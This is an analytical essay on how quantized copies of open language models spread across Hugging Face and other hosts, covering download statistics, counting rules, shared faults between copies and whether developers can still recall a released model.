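The best evidence on Hugging Face as a whole comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses the site's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face. The study covers 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads, after excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads and counting each user at most once a day per model.

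For the 2,875 most popular models, trained annotators recorded details such as whether the model was quantized. These models account for about half of all downloads.

| Year of download | Share from quantized models |
|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 3.8% |
| 2025, to August | 12.2% |

The share roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. Longpre and colleagues report a fivefold increase because they compare 2025 with all earlier years combined.

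Quantized models are common among people who run models at home, but their 12.2% share is of all downloads, including image classifiers, speech recognizers and many small models that search engines use. Text generators made up 20.3% of downloads in 2025, and models that generate several kinds of output made up another 3.3%. If nearly all the quantized downloads were of models in these two groups, about half of the groups' downloads were quantized. That is an upper estimate, because people quantize image models too.

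A few accounts that repackage other developers' models receive a large share of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, LM Studio's account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads, while DeepSeek, the most downloaded developer of original models, had 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries and put the combined share of lmstudio-community, mlx-community and comfy at over 22%. Comfy, which mostly repackages image and video models, had 5.4%, and the other two had 19.0% between them.

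A single quantized model can also be downloaded as often as a well-known original. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B had 1.0% of that year's downloads, the same share as DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 600 times its size.

Developers' own compressed versions are sometimes downloaded more than the originals. In Qwen's Qwen3.6 collection, the 8-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter model had 7.65 million downloads, compared with 6.45 million for the 16-bit version. The 8-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model also had more downloads than the 16-bit version, but the gap was smaller.

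In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 leading open language models and count the derivatives of each, meaning models that other people built from it. They exclude GGUF and MLX re-uploads because these are especially common for small, popular models and would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

Leaving quantized copies out of the derivative counts makes sense for studying which models developers build on, since rounding Qwen's weights doesn't create anything new. But it makes the counts unsuitable for estimating how many copies of a model exist, because the excluded files are the ones most people run at home.

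### What counts as a download

A model can consist of dozens of files, so counting every file would exaggerate its downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site normally counts only requests for one small file, usually the settings file `config.json`. Someone who fetches only the settings file therefore adds one download, the same as someone who fetches a full 55 GB checkpoint.

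In GGUF repositories, Hugging Face counts every file downloaded, because each can run by itself. A person who copies bartowski's whole Llama repository adds 24 downloads. Splitting a file also raises the count. Qwen's GGUF repository for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B offers the 8-bit version both as one file and in five parts, so downloading the same weights can add one download or five. Hugging Face notes that most people fetch a single GGUF file, so copying whole repositories probably explains only a small part of the largest totals.

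Repeated requests probably matter more. The site counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as its size. A program that sends a HEAD request at every start to check for a newer version adds a download each time without transferring any weights. Automated tests also add downloads when they run on fresh machines and fetch the model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small, outdated model.

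Hugging Face warns that its download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so they can count the same person more than once. For datasets, it counts all files that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, but it has no such rule for models. Publishers can get data on unique downloaders only through an add-on to the site's Enterprise Plus plan.

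Some download counts are too low. A reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains that if a repository has no file the site recognizes, its counter can stay at zero however many people use it. basecompute's Mac files use their own format, and the page shows no download figure. Users in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, noticed that even all-time totals can shrink, and nobody outside the company could tell whether this was a correction or an error.

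bartowski's 10.6 million downloads look different in this light. The repository had 140 likes, or one for every 76,000 downloads. In the same list, bartowski's repository for QwQ-32B-Preview had one like for every 1,200 downloads, and Google's original Gemma 7B had one for every 43. Likes accumulate over time while downloads cover a month, so these ratios are crude. Wu and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation between downloads and likes (0.36). Still, a gap this large suggests that some automated system was requesting the Llama files over and over.

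### What 5.1 million downloads could mean

In August 2026, Unsloth thanked its users for more than 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days, or about 12 per second. The download count does not show how many people had the model.

The download total covers all of Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files, not only the GGUF ones. Many people try two or three sizes before they find one that fits, and early users had a reason to download again when Unsloth replaced its preview files.

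The 5.1 million downloads would represent about half a million people if each made ten counted requests on average, or 51,000 if each made a hundred. Unsloth has not published the number of unique users, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

Other counters for the same model don't establish how many copies circulate. In early September, Qwen's page for the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B showed 6.7 million downloads in the previous month. LM Studio's catalog page for Qwen's model showed 1.1 million. The three numbers follow different counting rules and cover different periods, and the same person can be counted in all of them, so their sum would be meaningless.

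A single download can also put the model on many machines. If a company fetches one 17 GB file and copies it to 500 laptops over its own network, Hugging Face counts one download. Lambert and Brand point out that a large deployment may never contact the public site after its first download, and that cloud services often keep their own stored copies. They add that Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

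Some of these errors make the download count too high and others make it too low. Nobody knows their sizes, so the count can't be converted into a number of surviving files. It is more useful for comparing similar repositories over the same period. Judging whether a model can disappear doesn't require an exact number. Even if only one in a thousand of Unsloth's counted downloads left a file on a separate disk, there would be 5,100 such files.

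### Separate copies with shared faults

Two copies of a model can be only partly independent. One may survive if someone deletes the other, but both may have the same fault.

AlphaNeural's *Model Card for Qwen3.8-27B (GGUF, with vision)* shows that copies from different publishers may not be independent. AlphaNeural took five of Unsloth's quantized versions "as published" and added the part of the model that handles images. For the two smallest versions, it also took the prediction head from another Unsloth file. AlphaNeural is a separate publisher with its own site, so its copies could outlast Unsloth's. But any mistake in Unsloth's rounding is also in AlphaNeural's files, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

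The table compares several pairs of copies.

| Pair of copies | Could one survive if Hugging Face removed the other? | Would they share a rounding mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| bartowski's and LM Studio's files on Hugging Face | Only if the site left one of them up | Probably, since bartowski makes both |
| bartowski's and AtomicChat's files on Hugging Face | Only if the site left one of them up | Only if it came from llama.cpp or a shared setting |
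| Unsloth's files and AlphaNeural's | Yes, if AlphaNeural stores its own | Yes |
| A file on Hugging Face and the same file on a laptop | Yes | Yes |

All of these copies come from Qwen's weights. In *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of Qwen3.8-27B by Qwen*, bartowski links to Qwen's checkpoint as the original model, as most quantizers do. If training left a false belief or a hidden weakness in those weights, every copy probably has it too, except where rounding happens to disturb it. Answers from the 63 versions, released by five publishers, are therefore closer to one answer with varying amounts of noise than to 63 independent answers.

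### Many repositories on one site

The 268 quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are all on Hugging Face, so the company could remove them together. The model tree labels that help users discover copies would also help the company find them. Copies with missing or wrong labels would be harder to find. The company could search for identical files by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents), but this would miss new quantizations and files with extra parts, such as AlphaNeural's, because their checksums are different.

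A simple calculation shows how much the shared host matters. Suppose each of the 268 publishers had a 90% chance of deleting its repository, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would disappear is

0.9²⁶⁸ ≈ 0.0000000000005

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the host removes every copy at once. The chance of losing them all is then at least 5%, and adding a thousand repositories on the same site would barely change it. One copy on a second site would help much more, because if each site had an independent 5% chance of removing the model, the chance that both would remove it is 0.25%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others.

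Several sites besides Hugging Face carry open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page gives separate download commands for Ollama, LM Studio and Hugging Face, and Ollama has its own model library. But a program's catalog isn't always a separate store, because the program may fetch the files from Hugging Face in the background.

Other copies are in China. *llama-3.1-instruct*, a documentation page for software that runs models, lists Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, as sources for Meta's model. The code-hosting site GitCode's section for mirrors of Hugging Face repositories includes GGUF versions of Qwen3.6-27B in eight formats. A server belonging to the company OneThingAI has Qwen's (2026) page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, dated April 22. A listing doesn't prove that a site stores all the weights, and a mirror that updates automatically might delete a file when the source does.

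Where a copy is hosted matters because a court order or government request usually binds companies in one country. An American order could reach Hugging Face, including after its planned sale to NVIDIA, but would not directly bind ModelScope or GitCode. A developer that wanted to remove a model everywhere would need several companies to cooperate under different laws, and still could not delete copies on private disks.

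### Do quantizers make recall impossible?

Quantizers may make it impossible for a developer to withdraw a model by spreading so many copies among so many people. Alternatively, the first public downloads of the original may have already made withdrawal impossible, in which case the quantized copies don't affect the developer's chances.

On the question of complete erasure, the second view is much stronger. One person with the original checkpoint can publish it again, and anyone can then make new quantized versions from it. WizardLM-2 came back this way. People can also keep a model without hardware that can run it. A two-terabyte drive can store the 1.1 TB version of Mistral Large 4, even if the owner's computer can't load it.

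How soon recall fails depends on how many people hold a copy. If n people have one, and each has a chance p of publishing it again after a withdrawal, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People with a copy | Each has a 1% chance of republishing | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

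The formula assumes that people decide independently. But a withdrawal makes news, which could encourage many people to republish at once or, if there are legal threats, discourage nearly everyone.

For a famous model, the left-hand column fills up quickly even without quantizers. Qwen's page for the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 9,000 downloads an hour over the month. Many of those requests may have fetched only the settings file. But if one in a hundred fetched the whole model, more than 90 full copies were leaving the site every hour, and more than 1,000 people could have had one by the end of the first day. Republication would then be nearly certain already, and quantized copies would make it only slightly more likely.

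Quantizers could make a difference when few people have the original. This might happen because the developer notices a problem within minutes, or because the model is so large that hardly anyone can run it and few people download it in full. More people would download a 233 GB version that fits on a desktop computer, and each of them would have a file good enough to rebuild a working model. With miqu, the quantized files were the first public release, so in that case the two views describe the same event.

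A recall can also aim to stop most people from using the model rather than to erase it. This is more likely to succeed, because most users rely on ready-made files. If Hugging Face removed every copy of a model, the download commands in guides would fail, desktop programs that rely on the site could no longer download it, and newcomers would have to get a file from a stranger, with little means of checking it. This would put off many casual users, though probably not someone who badly wanted the model.

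Quantizers make it harder to recall a model by removing its public copies, because ordinary people download working files before the developer can act. Those people would keep their files, so removal would mainly reduce the number of new users, and that effect might not last. Anyone who still had the 16-bit model could make a new 4-bit file in a few minutes and upload it elsewhere.

Neither WizardLM-2 nor miqu shows how well a determined effort to remove a model would work. The download logs don't show this either, because Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so any model a developer had successfully withdrawn would be missing.
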